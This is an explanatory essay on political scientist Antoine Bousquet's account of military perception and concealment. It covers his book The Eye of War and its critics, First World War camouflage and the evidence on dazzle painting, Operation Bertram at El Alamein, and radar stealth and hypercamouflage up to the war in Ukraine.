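# Antoine Bousquet on camouflage, concealment and machine vision

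## Bousquet's account of seeing and hiding in war

Antoine Bousquet is a political scientist who writes on the history of war, science and technology. He spent 14 years at the University of London, ending as Reader in International Relations at Birkbeck College, and moved to the Swedish Defence University in June 2021, according to the university's *He wants to bridge war studies and strategic thinking* (2022). He is still an associate professor there, and since 2026 he has led a research network on artificial intelligence and war with his colleague Matthew Ford, according to the university's *New research network to explore AI and warfare* (2026).

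Bousquet's second book, *The Eye of War* (2018), is a history of how armed forces learned to find and strike targets at a distance. Most of it concerns instruments of sight, but one chapter, "Hiding", covers camouflage, decoys and disguise, which he treats as responses to those instruments. In January 2019 he summarised the argument in *The Eye of War: A Symposium*, the first post in a discussion on the blog The Disorder of Things, and he replied to four commentators at the end of the discussion.

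### The martial gaze

Bousquet calls military perception as a whole the "martial gaze". The term covers all the people, instruments and habits that serve "the rational organization of perception for the ends of military domination and control". Mariutti (2023) quotes this definition, from page 15 of Bousquet's book, at length in *O Olho da Guerra*.

The gaze has three functions. Sensing gathers information about the surroundings, and Bousquet begins its history with the telescope, unveiled in 1608. Imaging records that information in a medium that others can study, copy and pass on, and its central device is the aerial camera. Mapping ties the image to a place on the ground, for instance with a gridded map that gives every point its own coordinates. For example, a lens on an aircraft collects light from a gun battery behind a ridge. Hours later, an interpreter finds the battery in the photograph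 and uses the grid to send its position to gunners who never see the target.

In *Lethal visions*, an article that preceded the book, Bousquet (2017) divided targeting into four operations. Aiming aligns the line of sight with the line of fire. Ranging measures the distance, tracking follows a moving target and predicts where it will go, and guiding steers the weapon to the target's position.

Much of this builds on Paul Virilio, the French theorist of *War and Cinema*. Virilio argued that armies need a supply of images and sightings as they need ammunition or food, and called its production and delivery the "logistics of perception". Bousquet adopts this term and Virilio's claim that weapon and eye have come to share one function. In her review *When Looks Can Kill* (2019), Anna Feuer therefore finds his premise unoriginal, though she credits him with extending it. She also considers the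 soldiers whose eyes the machines replace and the civilians in the crosshairs. Mariutti sees a larger difference between Bousquet and Virilio. Virilio feared that machines would see for one another, with no picture for a human to look at, and would shut people out, while Bousquet describes people and devices as parts of one arrangement in which it becomes hard to tell who or what is seeing.

Bousquet sums up the resulting condition in three words from the American strategist Martin Libicki: "Visibility equals death." Libicki (1996) wrote them as a condition in *Information & Nuclear RMAs Compared*, arguing that if visibility equals death, conventional war turns from a collision of forces into "hide-and-go-seek". He expressly excluded irregular conflict and strategic nuclear war from the claim. By lethal visibility he meant knowing the position of each tank to within a weapon's kill radius,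 not just knowing that an enemy column is behind a hill. He quoted the defence official William Perry, who in 1978 had set out three separate aims: to see all high-value targets at any time, to hit whatever one sees, and to destroy whatever one hits.

In a statement for Birkbeck's notice about his book *The Eye of War*, Bousquet described a world "fast converging" on the point where armed forces can accurately strike anything they can perceive, wherever it is. The trend he describes is wider than Libicki's version because it includes the insurgents and suspected terrorists whom Libicki had set aside. Bousquet also combines Perry's three aims into one, although a visible target may still be out of range, too well protected or gone by the time the weapon arrives.

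### Linear perspective as a procedure

Bousquet's history begins with painting. He holds that linear perspective, worked out in fifteenth-century Italy, turned seeing into a "rational – and therefore automatable – procedure". Glass Bead's *The Perspectival Eye*, an essay that shares passages with the book, gives the details.

Leon Battista Alberti gave the first written rules of perspective in 1435. Straight lines of sight run from the eye to the edges of whatever it looks at, forming a pyramid with the eye at its tip. A picture is a flat slice through this pyramid. By similar triangles, an upright object of height *h* at distance *D* from the eye is *hd/D* tall on a picture plane at distance *d*, so an object twice as far away is drawn half as tall. A painter can therefore calculate how small a distant tower should look instead of judging it by feel.

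In the following century, Albrecht Dürer described a device that also removed the need to learn geometry. The operators run a string to a point on the object, note where it crosses the picture plane, transfer that position to a screen, and go on to the next point. Because the string stands in for the line of sight, nobody has to understand perspective or look at the object from the proper viewpoint.

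The rule of perspective links sizes in a picture to sizes in the world, so soldiers could also use it in reverse. In 1625 Pietro Accolti explained how to recover the layout of a fortress from a perspective drawing. A scouting party could draw the walls from a safe distance and bring back the material for a siege map.

A much later project tried to replace the human eye in guiding weapons. Feuer recounts from the book that in the 1940s the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at the image of a target on a screen. Three birds were to sit in each missile and steer it by their combined pecks. The project received $25,000 in federal money before it was cancelled.

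Feuer thinks the link between Renaissance geometry and present-day targeting is "a little strained", and too generic to sustain a chapter. She has a point about how much the link explains. Alberti's rule determines where a point in space will fall on a flat surface, which is what surveyors, range-finders and photographic mapmakers need, but it can't be used to decide whether the resulting shape is a tank or a lorry. The geometry therefore supports Bousquet's account of locating targets much better than it supports an account of recognising them, and camouflage and disguise often work by preventing recognition.

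### Why hiding never ends

Soldiers had less reason to hide when most killing took place at close range. Bousquet dates the change to the last decades of the nineteenth century, when accurate fire began to reach much further. An enemy could now hit soldiers it saw at a distance, so visibility became "a dangerous liability" (p. 155).

Bousquet next argues that every means of seeing registers some things well and others poorly, and that its targets can learn which. To hide from aerial photography, he notes, they had to study the lenses and film stock that the other side used. When a trick works, the enemy looks for a sensor that it does not fool. Radar got around much visual camouflage in this way, and aircraft designers responded with stealth. Feuer gives a clear example of this search. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American troops in Vietnam, conceded that there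 was "some validity" in likening them to a giant without eyes, because the enemy had hidden so well in the jungle. In the same address he looked forward to battlefields under surveillance 24 hours a day.

Bousquet stated the argument most compactly at the close of the symposium, in *Returning the Gaze*. Katharine Hall, a political geographer, had asked in *Linear Perspective, the Modern Subject, and the Martial Gaze* (2019) where his history left room for politics or a change of course. Bousquet admitted that he had no easy answer, and he doubted that a new philosophy or critical art would slow the growth of military perception. But he argued that hiding did work against it, by exploiting blind spots that are "the inevitable by-product of its workings". He drew from the history of war the lesson that "no advantage gained on the field of battle is ever final".

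Those two quotations make different kinds of claims. Bousquet presents blind spots as necessary: any gaze, however dominant, will have them because of how it works. He presents the claim that no advantage lasts as a lesson of history, so it is open to counterexamples. The equation of perceptibility with vulnerability is also historical, since it depends on weapons that did not always exist. The steps from blind spot to lost advantage, in which opponents find the blind spot and the other side responds with a new sensor, rest on cases such as radar and stealth. Bousquet's language sometimes makes these steps sound automatic, as when he writes that the gaze "secretes" the means of escaping it and calls total concealment "a logical correlate" of global targeting.

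Even if every sensor necessarily has a blind spot, the people it watches may not discover the weakness in time or have the means to exploit it. The phrase "never final" also leaves open how long an advantage lasts. A six-month lead can decide a campaign, and a counter-measure discovered after that is no use to the losers.

Advantages in sight also fade as more armies acquire the same technology, as Ford (2019) pointed out in *Totalising the State through Vision and War*. Libicki had foreseen this. He thought a middle-income country could assemble a serviceable system from drones, video cameras, satellite-navigation receivers and night-vision goggles bought on the open market. A history of lost advantages is therefore weaker evidence for the power of camouflage than it looks, because some of those advantages were lost to rivals who had bought the same equipment.

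For Bousquet, hiding offers no escape from the contest, because each success "impels" the further development of the gaze. In the most extreme response, fighters pass as civilians until they attack. Bousquet calls this hypercamouflage, after the philosopher Reza Negarestani, and fears that it will turn military surveillance on the societies it is supposed to protect.

### Machinic history and the charge of determinism

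Bousquet calls his method "machinic history" and distinguishes it from a history of machines, which might follow the aerial camera from one model to the next. A machinic history also asks how the camera worked together with the aircraft, the trained interpreter and the staff who acted on the pictures, because a device lasts only as part of such a group. With this method he wants to avoid choosing between technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and society follows, and social construction, which holds that social interests decide what a technology becomes. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024) he recalled that when he entered the discipline, the "anathema" of technological determinism had kept scholars from examining how devices work. He writes on page 16 of the book that technical objects have "their own form of material agency". They limit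 what people using them can do and do not carry out human wishes neutrally.

Oliver Belcher, a geographer at Durham University, was not persuaded that this avoids the problem. In a review for *Society and Space*, he agreed that Bousquet does not write as if history had always been heading for the drone, but he could not tell who or what causes the changes that the book records. Bousquet attributes them to an "unfolding of general sociotechnical dispositions", which Belcher called vague and unsatisfying. Bousquet says little about military contractors and their profits, or about the fighters who sabotaged better-equipped armies. Belcher's example is the Viet Minh, who routinely cut the telegraph wires linking French outposts and plantations to Hanoi and Saigon. In 1950–51, the first year of its aid programme, the United States supplied the French Army with 3,500 radio sets, which had no telegraph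 wires to cut. Belcher therefore charges Bousquet with a "weak" technological determinism, in which the outcome is open but technology seems to be the only thing driving change.

Bousquet states on page 13 that precision targeting "is not the preordained outcome of technological evolution". Elsewhere his wording suggests the opposite. On page 29 he calls the transfer of perception from living bodies to machines "incremental but inexorable", and in the 2019 reply he again writes of a "seemingly inexorable logic". His account largely leaves out contractors and budgets, which gives readers little to weigh against this language, so Belcher's complaint seems fair where the growth of sensors is concerned.

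This objection has less force against the account of hiding, because an enemy's wish to survive is reason enough to hide. The Viet Minh case even follows the pattern Bousquet describes, in which the weaker side finds a weakness and the stronger side re-equips. But Belcher is right that "hiding" does not cover cutting a wire, which attacks the network that carries reports and orders rather than concealing anyone. Hall named racial violence as a further omission. She considers it often a key driver of this history, and including it would change the picture of who is targeted.

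### What the gaze fails to see

Feuer's most serious criticism is that Bousquet spends too long on what military sight can do and too little on its limits, although he does call the pursuit of the perfect weapon a "quixotic quest". She wanted more about mistakes such as the American bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed more than 40 people.

The political theorist Jairus Grove read the same book very differently. In *A Martial Gaze Conscious of Itself*, he described it as a "bumpy, contingent, and unpredictable history of failures and successes", full of prototypes that never reached the field. He warned readers not to assume that Bousquet believed a gadget worked just because he described it in detail, and he quoted Bousquet's scorn for the "self-serving claims routinely made about the capabilities of military technology". Grove, who knows Bousquet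 personally and is sympathetic to him, still conceded that parts of the book make the whole planet seem to be rushing towards total surveillance and instant, accurate killing.

Bousquet does not credit the gaze with winning wars. In his reply to the symposium, he wrote that the War on Terror, judged on its own terms, had produced only more "failure and disappointment" despite its precision.

Mariutti reports that destroying a building took some 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and about 300 in Vietnam, and that one guided missile is now enough. These figures measure how reliably a weapon hits the point someone has chosen, but neither they nor the cancelled prototypes show how often the choice is right. Yet Bousquet's case for hiding depends on errors in that choice. If blind spots are an inevitable product of how the gaze works, it will produce errors even when nobody is attempting deception,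 as with the hospital, whose patients and staff were not hiding from anyone.

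## Camouflage, dazzle painting and dummies, 1880s to 1945

From the late seventeenth century, European armies dressed their soldiers in bright colours and showy hats. In a passage on page 155 that Mariutti quotes, Bousquet explains that these uniforms built cohesion and pride, made the wearers look bigger and more frightening, and helped soldiers recognise their own side through gun smoke. Being seen added little danger, because a musket killed at only about 75 m, by Mariutti's figures, and the smoke from every shot gave away the shooter's position anyway.

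Rifling and smokeless powder ended this arrangement. Rifling, spiral grooves in the barrel that spin the bullet, made fire accurate at much greater distances. From the 1880s, smokeless powder let soldiers shoot without revealing where they were. By the First World War, infantrymen could hit a target at 300 m and the heaviest guns could reach 20 km. Bousquet illustrates the new advantage with the Boer sniper in South Africa around 1900.

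Armies were slow to respond to the danger of being seen. A French chemist helped make visibility dangerous by producing the first successful smokeless powder in 1884, yet French infantry marched to war in August 1914 in red trousers. This thirty-year delay is hard to reconcile with the passages where Bousquet makes concealment sound like an automatic response to sight.

### Hiding from the camera

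Before aircraft, troops beyond the reach of enemy telescopes did not need to hide. By 1915 an aerial camera could record a gun battery miles behind the front, and long-range artillery could then shell it. That year the French army formed a camouflage section under the painter Lucien-Victor Guirand de Scévola and recruited painters, sculptors and theatre set designers. Painters know how to make a flat canvas look deep, but as Mariutti points out, these recruits had to make solid objects look flat. Gertrude Stein recalled, in a passage that appears in the London Review of Books' *DPM*, that Picasso claimed camouflage as a Cubist invention when he saw his first camouflaged truck pass through Paris.

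The section's false trees hid observers from soldiers on the ground. Artists measured and sketched a dead tree near the front line, then built a hollow steel copy with imitation bark. At night, while artillery covered the noise, a work party felled the original and put up the copy, and an observer climbed inside.

Fooling a camera required different knowledge. A photograph taken from directly overhead flattens the ground, so interpreters looked for tracks and for shadows, which reveal height and shape. Painting a gun changed neither its shadow nor the tracks leading to it. Most photographic plates of the time also responded strongly to blue light and barely to red, so a net and a field that looked the same colour to the eye could appear as different greys in a photograph.

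Interpreters could also compare photographs taken on different days, so a net that appeared overnight was itself a clue. In *Hide and Seek* (2012), the historian Hanna Rose Shell distinguishes static, serial and dynamic camouflage. According to MIT's summary of the book, each reflects the kind of photographic reconnaissance it had to counter. This supports Bousquet's view that people who hide must study the enemy's instruments.

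On page 158, in another passage that Mariutti quotes, Bousquet distinguishes between photographic interpreters and bomber crews. An interpreter usually saw a site from directly above and had time to study the picture, while the crew of an approaching bomber saw it at a slant and might have only seconds to find it. Camouflage that failed against the interpreter could therefore still spoil the bombing by delaying the crew's recognition of the target.

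The techniques differ in what they hide from the observer. Blending copies the colours and textures of the surroundings so that nobody notices the object. Disruption uses strong contrasts to break up an outline, so that an observer who notices the object cannot tell its shape. Abbott Thayer, an American painter who studied animal coloration, worked out both before the war. Imitation leaves the object in plain view but makes it look like something else, as with the steel tree. A decoy is an imitation with no real target behind it. On page 177, Bousquet treats decoys as the inverse of camouflage because they display a false target instead of concealing a real one, and he observes that an army can generally fake anything it can camouflage.

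### Dazzle painting and the torpedo

Attempts to blend ships into their surroundings mostly failed because light, weather and water keep changing at sea. Norman Wilkinson, a marine painter and naval reserve lieutenant, started from this failure in a letter to the Admiralty, *Lieutenant Norman Wilkinson, to Rear Admiral Clement Greatorex, Director of Naval Equipment* (1917). He wrote that a submarine's crew sees a ship against the sky and will probably have found it already by its smoke. If the ship is painted one even colour, its shape reveals its course.

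He therefore proposed "extreme contrasts of colour and shapes" to deceive the attacker about the ship's size and course. The shapes had to be large enough to keep the ship from becoming recognisable at a short distance, but small enough to hide her proportions. Painters gave every ship a different pattern, with a different one on each side, so that the enemy could not get used to any design. The zoologist John Graham Kerr had proposed breaking up ships' outlines in 1914, and historians still dispute who deserves the credit. About 4,000 merchant ships and more than 400 warships received dazzle patterns, at a cost of £2.5 million in 1918, according to *Blodgett's (1919) "Ship camouflage" 105 years on* (Meese and Strong, 2025).

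Mariutti, summarising Bousquet's pages on dazzle, describes it as a defence against gunners on enemy ships. Wilkinson's letter is about submarines, whose torpedoes were slower than shells, which made their attacks easier to spoil. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, put the speed of a German torpedo of the period at 35 knots, or 18 m/s. The submarine commander had to fire well ahead of a moving ship, at the point where ship and torpedo would meet.

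Let *v* be the ship's speed, *u* the torpedo's speed, and *α* the angle between the ship's course and the line from the ship to the submarine. In the time *t* before they meet, the ship travels *vt* and the torpedo *ut*. Those distances form two sides of a triangle, and the law of sines gives the angle *θ* by which the commander must aim ahead of the ship:

sin *θ* = (*v*/*u*) sin *α*

Time and distance cancel out, so wrong estimates of speed and course spoiled the aim, but a wrong estimate of range did not, as long as the torpedo could run far enough.

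A torpedo needs about 56 seconds to run 1,000 m. If the commander misjudges the speed of a ship crossing at right angles by 1 m/s (about two knots), the ship will be roughly 56 m from the expected spot, so a torpedo aimed at the middle of a 100 m ship would just miss.

Errors in judging course are less likely to cause a miss. Suppose the same ship is 1,000 m away and approaching at 8 m/s, with *α* at 50°. A commander who reads the angle as 57° will send the torpedo about 27 m to one side of the ship's centre. The ship is still about 77 m wide when seen from that direction, so the torpedo hits. If he reads the angle as 80°, the torpedo passes about 80 m from the centre and clearly misses. Once there is an error, distance matters, and at 2,000 m even the 7° error would make the torpedo miss.

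Wilkinson wrote in 1919 that the main purpose of dazzle painting was to mislead a submarine's commander when he first sighted the ship, so that he took up a poor position. A submerged submarine was slow, so a commander who set off in the wrong direction might never get a shot.

### Whether dazzle painting worked

The Royal Navy's leaders did not know. In April 1918 the First Sea Lord thought it hardly possible to judge whether dazzle worked in war conditions, according to *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026), a blog's summary of an archive file. He asked for a small committee, with the Director of Statistics among its members, to go through the results month by month. It finished its report on 31 July. The Admiralty's figures from that year point in both directions:

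| | Dazzle-painted ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which a submarine attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |
| Ships over 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% |

The lower share of hits amidships would be expected if the paint spoiled the attackers' aim. But the dazzle-painted ships were also much larger, and size affects both how tempting a ship is to attack and whether it survives a hit. These figures can't separate the effect of the paint from the effect of size.

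Total losses don't show whether dazzle worked either. Lovell and colleagues report that the number of Allied ships hit rose from 1,523 in 1916 to 3,725 in 1917, the year dazzle was introduced, then fell to 1,649 in 1918. But submarine activity tripled in 1917, and historians usually credit convoys for the later fall. American officials often pointed out that submarines had sunk only about 1% of their dazzle-painted ships, but they gave no comparable rate for unpainted ones. The British Admiralty concluded only that dazzle "cannot possibly assist the submarine".

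In 1919 Leo Blodgett, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first experiment to measure the illusion. He placed painted model ships on a moving belt that represented the sea. Six observers viewed them through a periscope from a simulated distance of one or two kilometres and turned a dial to show each ship's apparent heading. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60° across 12 dazzle designs, and almost none for ships painted plain grey or black.

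Meese and Strong, vision scientists at Aston University, rechecked Blodgett's tables. They discarded 40 of the 288 entries, mostly because the arithmetic was wrong or the error exceeded 90°, which can happen when an observer mistakes the stern for the bow. They also found a more serious fault: Blodgett had averaged the size of the errors without regard to their direction. Errors of 30° to one side and 30° to the other therefore averaged 30°, although they show no consistent effect of the paint.

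Restoring the directions of the errors showed that observers misjudged ships coming towards them by 31.4° on average, and ships going away by 18.0° in the opposite direction. In both cases they saw the ship as closer to parallel with the horizon than it was. The designs used false perspective to make the bow seem to turn away from the viewer, so paint alone would have produced errors in the same direction in both cases.

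Half the sum of the two errors, about 25°, therefore measures the pull of the horizon, and half the difference, about 7°, measures the twist that the paint added. The twist was probably real, since all 12 designs produced it in the intended direction, which would happen by chance only once in 4,096 times. But it was much smaller than Blodgett's headline figures suggested.

The horizon effect occurs because, at a distance, a long thin ship angled slightly towards the viewer has almost the same outline as one angled slightly away, and without better clues people settle on a heading between the two. The effect does not depend on paint, so Blodgett's near-perfect results for grey ships looked suspicious. Meese and Strong tested them by showing 16 volunteers photographs of his models, some in dazzle and some edited to plain grey. The horizon effect was 19.4° for both. Dazzle shifted the perceived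 heading by only 3.1° relative to grey.

Lovell and colleagues had reached a similar result with a computer model of the liner *Mauretania*. Sixteen people judged its heading in plain grey and in five patterns. The ship's actual wartime design twisted the perceived course only about 1° more than grey did. A regular grid of circles drawn in strong false perspective twisted it by about 10° in total, against 3.6° for grey.

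They then fed these errors into simulated torpedo attacks at 500 to 1,000 m. Overall, the patterns gave little or no more protection than grey paint. The twist added to the horizon error for ships coming towards the submarine, but cancelled part of it for ships going away, which improved the commander's estimate. A strong twist did help a long, fast ship at the greater distances when the commander was experienced enough to resist the horizon effect, though few wartime designs had false perspective as strong as the circles.

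Dazzle is less likely to have protected ships by distorting their apparent speed. In *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011) found that such patterns change how fast an object seems to move, but mainly at high speeds. Their patterns crossed the field of view at about 20° a second. A 100 m ship a kilometre away, moving at the highest speed its hull allowed, would cover 0.7° a second.

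Dazzle may still have had some benefit. The two modern studies, which share an author, Tim Meese, measured consistent bias more than confusion. One U-boat captain recalled that he couldn't tell that a painted ship was a single vessel, or which way she was going, until she came within half a mile. Dazzle may also have made it harder to identify the type of ship, and so to guess her speed. Lovell and colleagues cite a test in which dazzle cut a recognition program's accuracy from 72% to 56% in bright weather. Their own simulation started with the submarine in a good firing position, so it didn't test the early mistake that Wilkinson most wanted to cause.

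The results still cast doubt on Bousquet's description of camouflage since the First World War as an effort to "systematically exploit" blind spots in human sight and its instruments. Submarine commanders did have a large blind spot, the horizon effect, but Meese and Strong found no mention of it in the wartime literature. All five of Lovell's patterns weakened the effect, two of them significantly, apparently because the painted lines made a ship's solid shape easier to see. So the navies may have spent part of their £2.5 million reducing the enemy's best-established error. They painted thousands of ships, which shows how badly they wanted a counter-measure but not that the paint worked.

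Dazzle's effectiveness depended on a few degrees of twist in the ship's apparent heading, the ship's length and the firing distance, so a history that records only the technique's aim is not enough to judge whether it worked.

### Operation Bertram

The evidence is better for a deception on land in the Second World War. In the autumn of 1942 the British Eighth Army was preparing to attack German and Italian positions at El Alamein in Egypt. It could not hide in open desert, where enemy aircraft could photograph everything it did. The planners of Operation Bertram therefore tried to use those photographs to convince the enemy that the attack would come in the south, not the north, and later than planned. Geoffrey Barkas, a film-maker in civilian life, led the camouflage unit that built the props.

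In the north, the army parked lorries in the future assembly area for weeks, until they were a familiar sight. Tanks then replaced the lorries at night, each under a "Sunshield", a light, lorry-shaped cover. The army put dummy tanks in the area the real ones had left. A photo interpreter who compared one day's photographs with the next would see the same number of tanks and lorries in the same places. The army also stacked petrol tins against the walls of old trenches, where they hardly altered the shadows.

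In the south the camoufleurs built decoys that they wanted the enemy to notice. They laid a false water pipeline made of empty petrol tins beside an open trench. Each night workers filled in a stretch of trench and moved the tins forward to the next, slowly enough to suggest that the pipeline would not be ready by 23 October, the actual date of the attack. They also set up dummy guns and let them look neglected so that the enemy would recognise them as fakes. They later replaced the dummies with real guns, which this deception could protect as long as the enemy did not check again.

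Forsyth (2012), in *From Dazzle to the Desert*, objects to histories that treat camouflage as a harmless, purely protective technology. Operation Bertram supports her objection, because its purpose was to prepare an assault. It also complicates Bousquet's account of hiding as a response to the martial gaze. The Eighth Army was the stronger side, with about 195,000 troops and 1,029 tanks against the enemy's 116,000 and 547, and it hid to strike first.

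The deception helped keep the German 21st Panzer Division in the south until 26 October, three days after the main attack began in the north. British troops also made a real attack in the south, which kept the defenders uncertain. Despite the surprise, the battle lasted until 4 November, and the Eighth Army suffered more than 13,000 casualties.

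## Radar, stealth and hiding among civilians, 1940 to the war in Ukraine

Paint, nets and canvas covers made objects harder to see in visible light. By 1940 British coastal stations were following German bombers with radar, which sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an object 150 km away, because the pulse travels 300 km there and back in that time. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a metal aircraft reflects the pulse whatever its colour.

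Thermal cameras detected painted targets in a different way, by picking up the infrared radiation that every warm object gives off. At human body temperature, this radiation is strongest at a wavelength of about ten micrometres, nearly twenty times that of green light. A soldier whose uniform matches the grass can therefore still show up brightly against cooler ground.

Anyone hiding now had to avoid detection at these wavelengths too. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of foil strips about 27 cm long. The strips were half the wavelength of the main German gun-laying radar, so they returned strong echoes and swamped the operators' screens with false targets. Some later methods were much cruder. According to Kirichenko's *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare* (2025), Hezbollah used fire-suppression blankets to hide missile launch sites from Israeli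 aircraft in the Second Lebanon War of 2006.

### How stealth shrinks an echo

Stealth weakens an aircraft's own echo instead of adding false ones, as foil does. Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, the cross-sectional area of a metal sphere that would return the same echo. This can differ greatly from the aircraft's actual size. A flat plate facing the radar returns the pulse like a mirror, and plates that meet at right angles can return it from many directions. Designers therefore tilt the surfaces so that most of the pulse bounces away from the radar. They also avoid right angles between the tail fins and wings, and place the engines deep inside the aircraft because their blades reflect strongly.

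Absorbent coatings reduce some of the remaining radar reflection. Particles of carbon or iron in the coating turn some of the radio energy into heat. Some coatings also make the wave cancel itself. Part of the wave reflects from the outer surface and part from the metal underneath. If the coating is a quarter of a wavelength thick, the second part travels half a wavelength further, so its crests meet the troughs of the first.

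A weaker echo shortens the radar's range by less than one might expect. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, so its strength there falls with the square of the distance *R*. The echo spreads out again on the way back, which brings in a second square. For an aircraft with cross-section *σ*, the strength of the returning echo is therefore proportional to *σ*/*R*⁴. A radar needs some minimum strength to pick the echo out of the noise, so its maximum range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section:

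*R*ₘₐₓ ∝ *σ*^(1/4)

If a radar can detect an aircraft with a cross-section of 10 m² at 300 km, cutting the cross-section to a ten-thousandth, or 10 cm², reduces the range only to a tenth, or 30 km, because detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section.

When radar detection range falls to a tenth, the defenders' warning time against an aircraft flying at 900 km/h drops from 20 minutes to two. Stations 400 km apart, which used to overlap, now have gaps of 340 km in their coverage. The defenders would need transmitters 10,000 times as strong to recover the lost range by power alone.

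This cost helps explain why, in Bousquet's account, the other side responds to a successful counter-measure with a different sensor and not just a stronger version of the old one. Stealth works less well against radar with long wavelengths. A quarter-wave coating is less than a centimetre thick against a 3 cm radar, but would need to be about half a metre thick against a 2 m radar. Shaping also works poorly when the wave is as long as the surface meant to deflect it. In March 1999 a Yugoslav missile crew shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft, which the crew's commander said they had found with an old metre-wave radar.

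Stealth fits less well with Bousquet's picture of hiding as resistance to the martial gaze, because the country with the best sensors built it. As JED's *Hiding in plain sight* (2022) recounts, the United States developed stealth aircraft in the 1970s and 1980s together with new targeting sensors, satellite communications and satellite navigation. It combined these in a network meant to offset the Soviet Union's advantage in tanks, and used an early version of the network against Iraqi ground forces in 1991.

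### Dispersal, swarming and hypercamouflage

Most of the people American aircraft hunted after 2001 could not build such machines. Bousquet describes a response open to them that he considers "more fundamental" than any technical trick. Fighters can move to jungles, mountains or cities, where trees, slopes and walls block the view, and they can scatter so that no single strike kills many of them.

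*Disappearance battlefield age global targeting* (2017), a University of Birmingham transcript of a talk from the period when Bousquet was finishing the book, develops both ideas. The transcript does not name the speaker, but the argument and much of the wording match Bousquet's. The speaker adds tunnels to the list of refuges, noting that some in Vietnam ran beneath American bases for years before the Americans noticed.

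Scattered fighters still have to attack together at some point. In swarming, small units stay apart, converge on a target from several directions, strike and separate again. They are exposed as a group only briefly, but they need good communications to arrive at the same time. American theorists began to promote the tactic in the 1990s. The speaker thinks groups with much simpler equipment have often done it better, and cites the attacks in Mumbai and Paris, where small teams coordinated by mobile phone.

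In hypercamouflage, which Negarestani defined as "a silent and fluid military infiltration" of civil society, fighters hide among people instead of in terrain. Stealth reduces an aircraft's signature, whereas a fighter in ordinary clothes keeps a complete signature that matches everyone else's in the street. A sharper camera is little help, because the observer can already see the person and only needs to know what they intend.

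### The disappearing battlefield

Bousquet fears that hypercamouflage will turn military surveillance on domestic societies. He also expects the battlefield to disappear, and he calls these developments two sides of the same coin. He does not set out every step, but his reasoning seems to be as follows. If an army can strike whatever it identifies anywhere on earth, even a remote valley is unsafe. The best cover left is a crowd of civilians, whom the army may not lawfully attack. To find its enemies, the army must watch the whole crowd, and it brings the war to wherever it finds them.

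Most of the people under surveillance will be innocent. In a city of a million inhabitants, 100 of them fighters, a screening method that correctly classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians would pick out 99 fighters and about 10,000 civilians.

The Birmingham talk illustrates the last step with the "kill box", a block of space in which aircrews may fire at will for a limited time. In the Gulf War of 1991, a kill box could be as large as New York City. In the later campaign against terrorism, it could shrink to the area around one person, in a country where the United States was not officially at war. Soldiers used to be allowed to kill because they were in a war zone, but the speaker argues that the presence of a target now turns a place into a war zone.

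Bousquet stated the conclusion for a wider public in an essay in the magazine *Aeon*. Birkbeck's *The battlefield is dead* quotes his claim that clashes of massed troops "have largely vanished from the contemporary landscape of war".

### Objections to the thesis

Feuer doubts the first step of this argument. Guerrillas hid among civilians long before anyone had surveillance drones, and she quotes Mao Zedong's advice of 1937 that they should move among the people "as the fish swims in the sea". Mao's fighters had reasons for this unrelated to global targeting, since villagers could feed them and supply recruits. Precision strikes may have given fighters another reason to hide among civilians, but they can't explain how the practice began.

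The examples that Feuer takes from the book also have different causes, and only some are responses to being watched from the air. A suicide bomber wears ordinary clothes to get close to the target. The "little green men" whom Russia sent to Crimea in 2014 carried rifles openly and wore uniforms without insignia, so they hid which state had sent them but not the fact that they were soldiers.

The war in Ukraine supports Belcher's point that "hiding" leaves out sabotage such as the Viet Minh's wire-cutting. Each side jams the radio links of the other's drones, and Kirichenko reports that both have responded by controlling some drones through fibre-optic cable. The French army in Indochina made the opposite move, from cable to radio. The two sides in Ukraine keep countering each other's methods, as in Bousquet's history of camouflage, but they are fighting over the connection between the sensor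 and the weapon.

Dan Öberg, a war scholar at the Swedish Defence University, accepts that the battlefield has disappeared but gives another reason. In *Requiem for the Battlefield* (2019), he dates the change to the end of the eighteenth century, when French staff officers began to treat battle as something to plan and administer from a distance. The physical field then lost its importance, and a model made up of target lists, timetables and zones on a map replaced it. If he is right, the process began before better sensors, which met a demand for maps and images that military bureaucracies had already created.

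Ford is more concerned with the consequences. In his view, Western armies wanted decisive battles, and their enemies frustrated them by hiding. The armies kept buying better means of finding small, fleeting targets, and their opponents found better ways to avoid detection. Each success was tactical, and the pursuit of hidden enemies crowded out the search for a political settlement. Ford adds that European officers of the nineteenth century tended to see concealment as uncivilised. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, but such an attitude would help explain why the French army still wore red trousers in 1914.

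In his reply to the symposium, Bousquet largely agreed with Ford about the War on Terror. He wrote that an army loses sight of the enemy's political character when it treats a person only as a risk score or a node in a network. But he warned against the idea of a single, unchanging Western way of war. Citing the historian Russell Weigley, he noted that European states had consistently sought decisive battles only between 1631 and 1815, and that even Napoleon's victories had not brought a lasting peace. The world wars did produce clear outcomes, but through attrition.

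That history weakens part of Ford's case. If battles rarely settled political disputes even when armies stood in full view, hidden enemies can't be the only reason wars fail to produce a settlement. Ford's narrower point still holds, because an army can devote its attention and money to finding individuals while the political problem remains.

Neither Feuer nor Belcher took part in the symposium, and Bousquet's reply addresses neither of them. Their objections therefore stand unanswered there.

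### The front in Ukraine

Bousquet published his forecast before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the comparison with that war is an inference, not his own. Russia began with large columns of armoured vehicles, the kind of massed force he thought had largely vanished. The two armies then settled along a front that, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), is more than 700 miles (about 1,100 km) long and has barely moved in four years.

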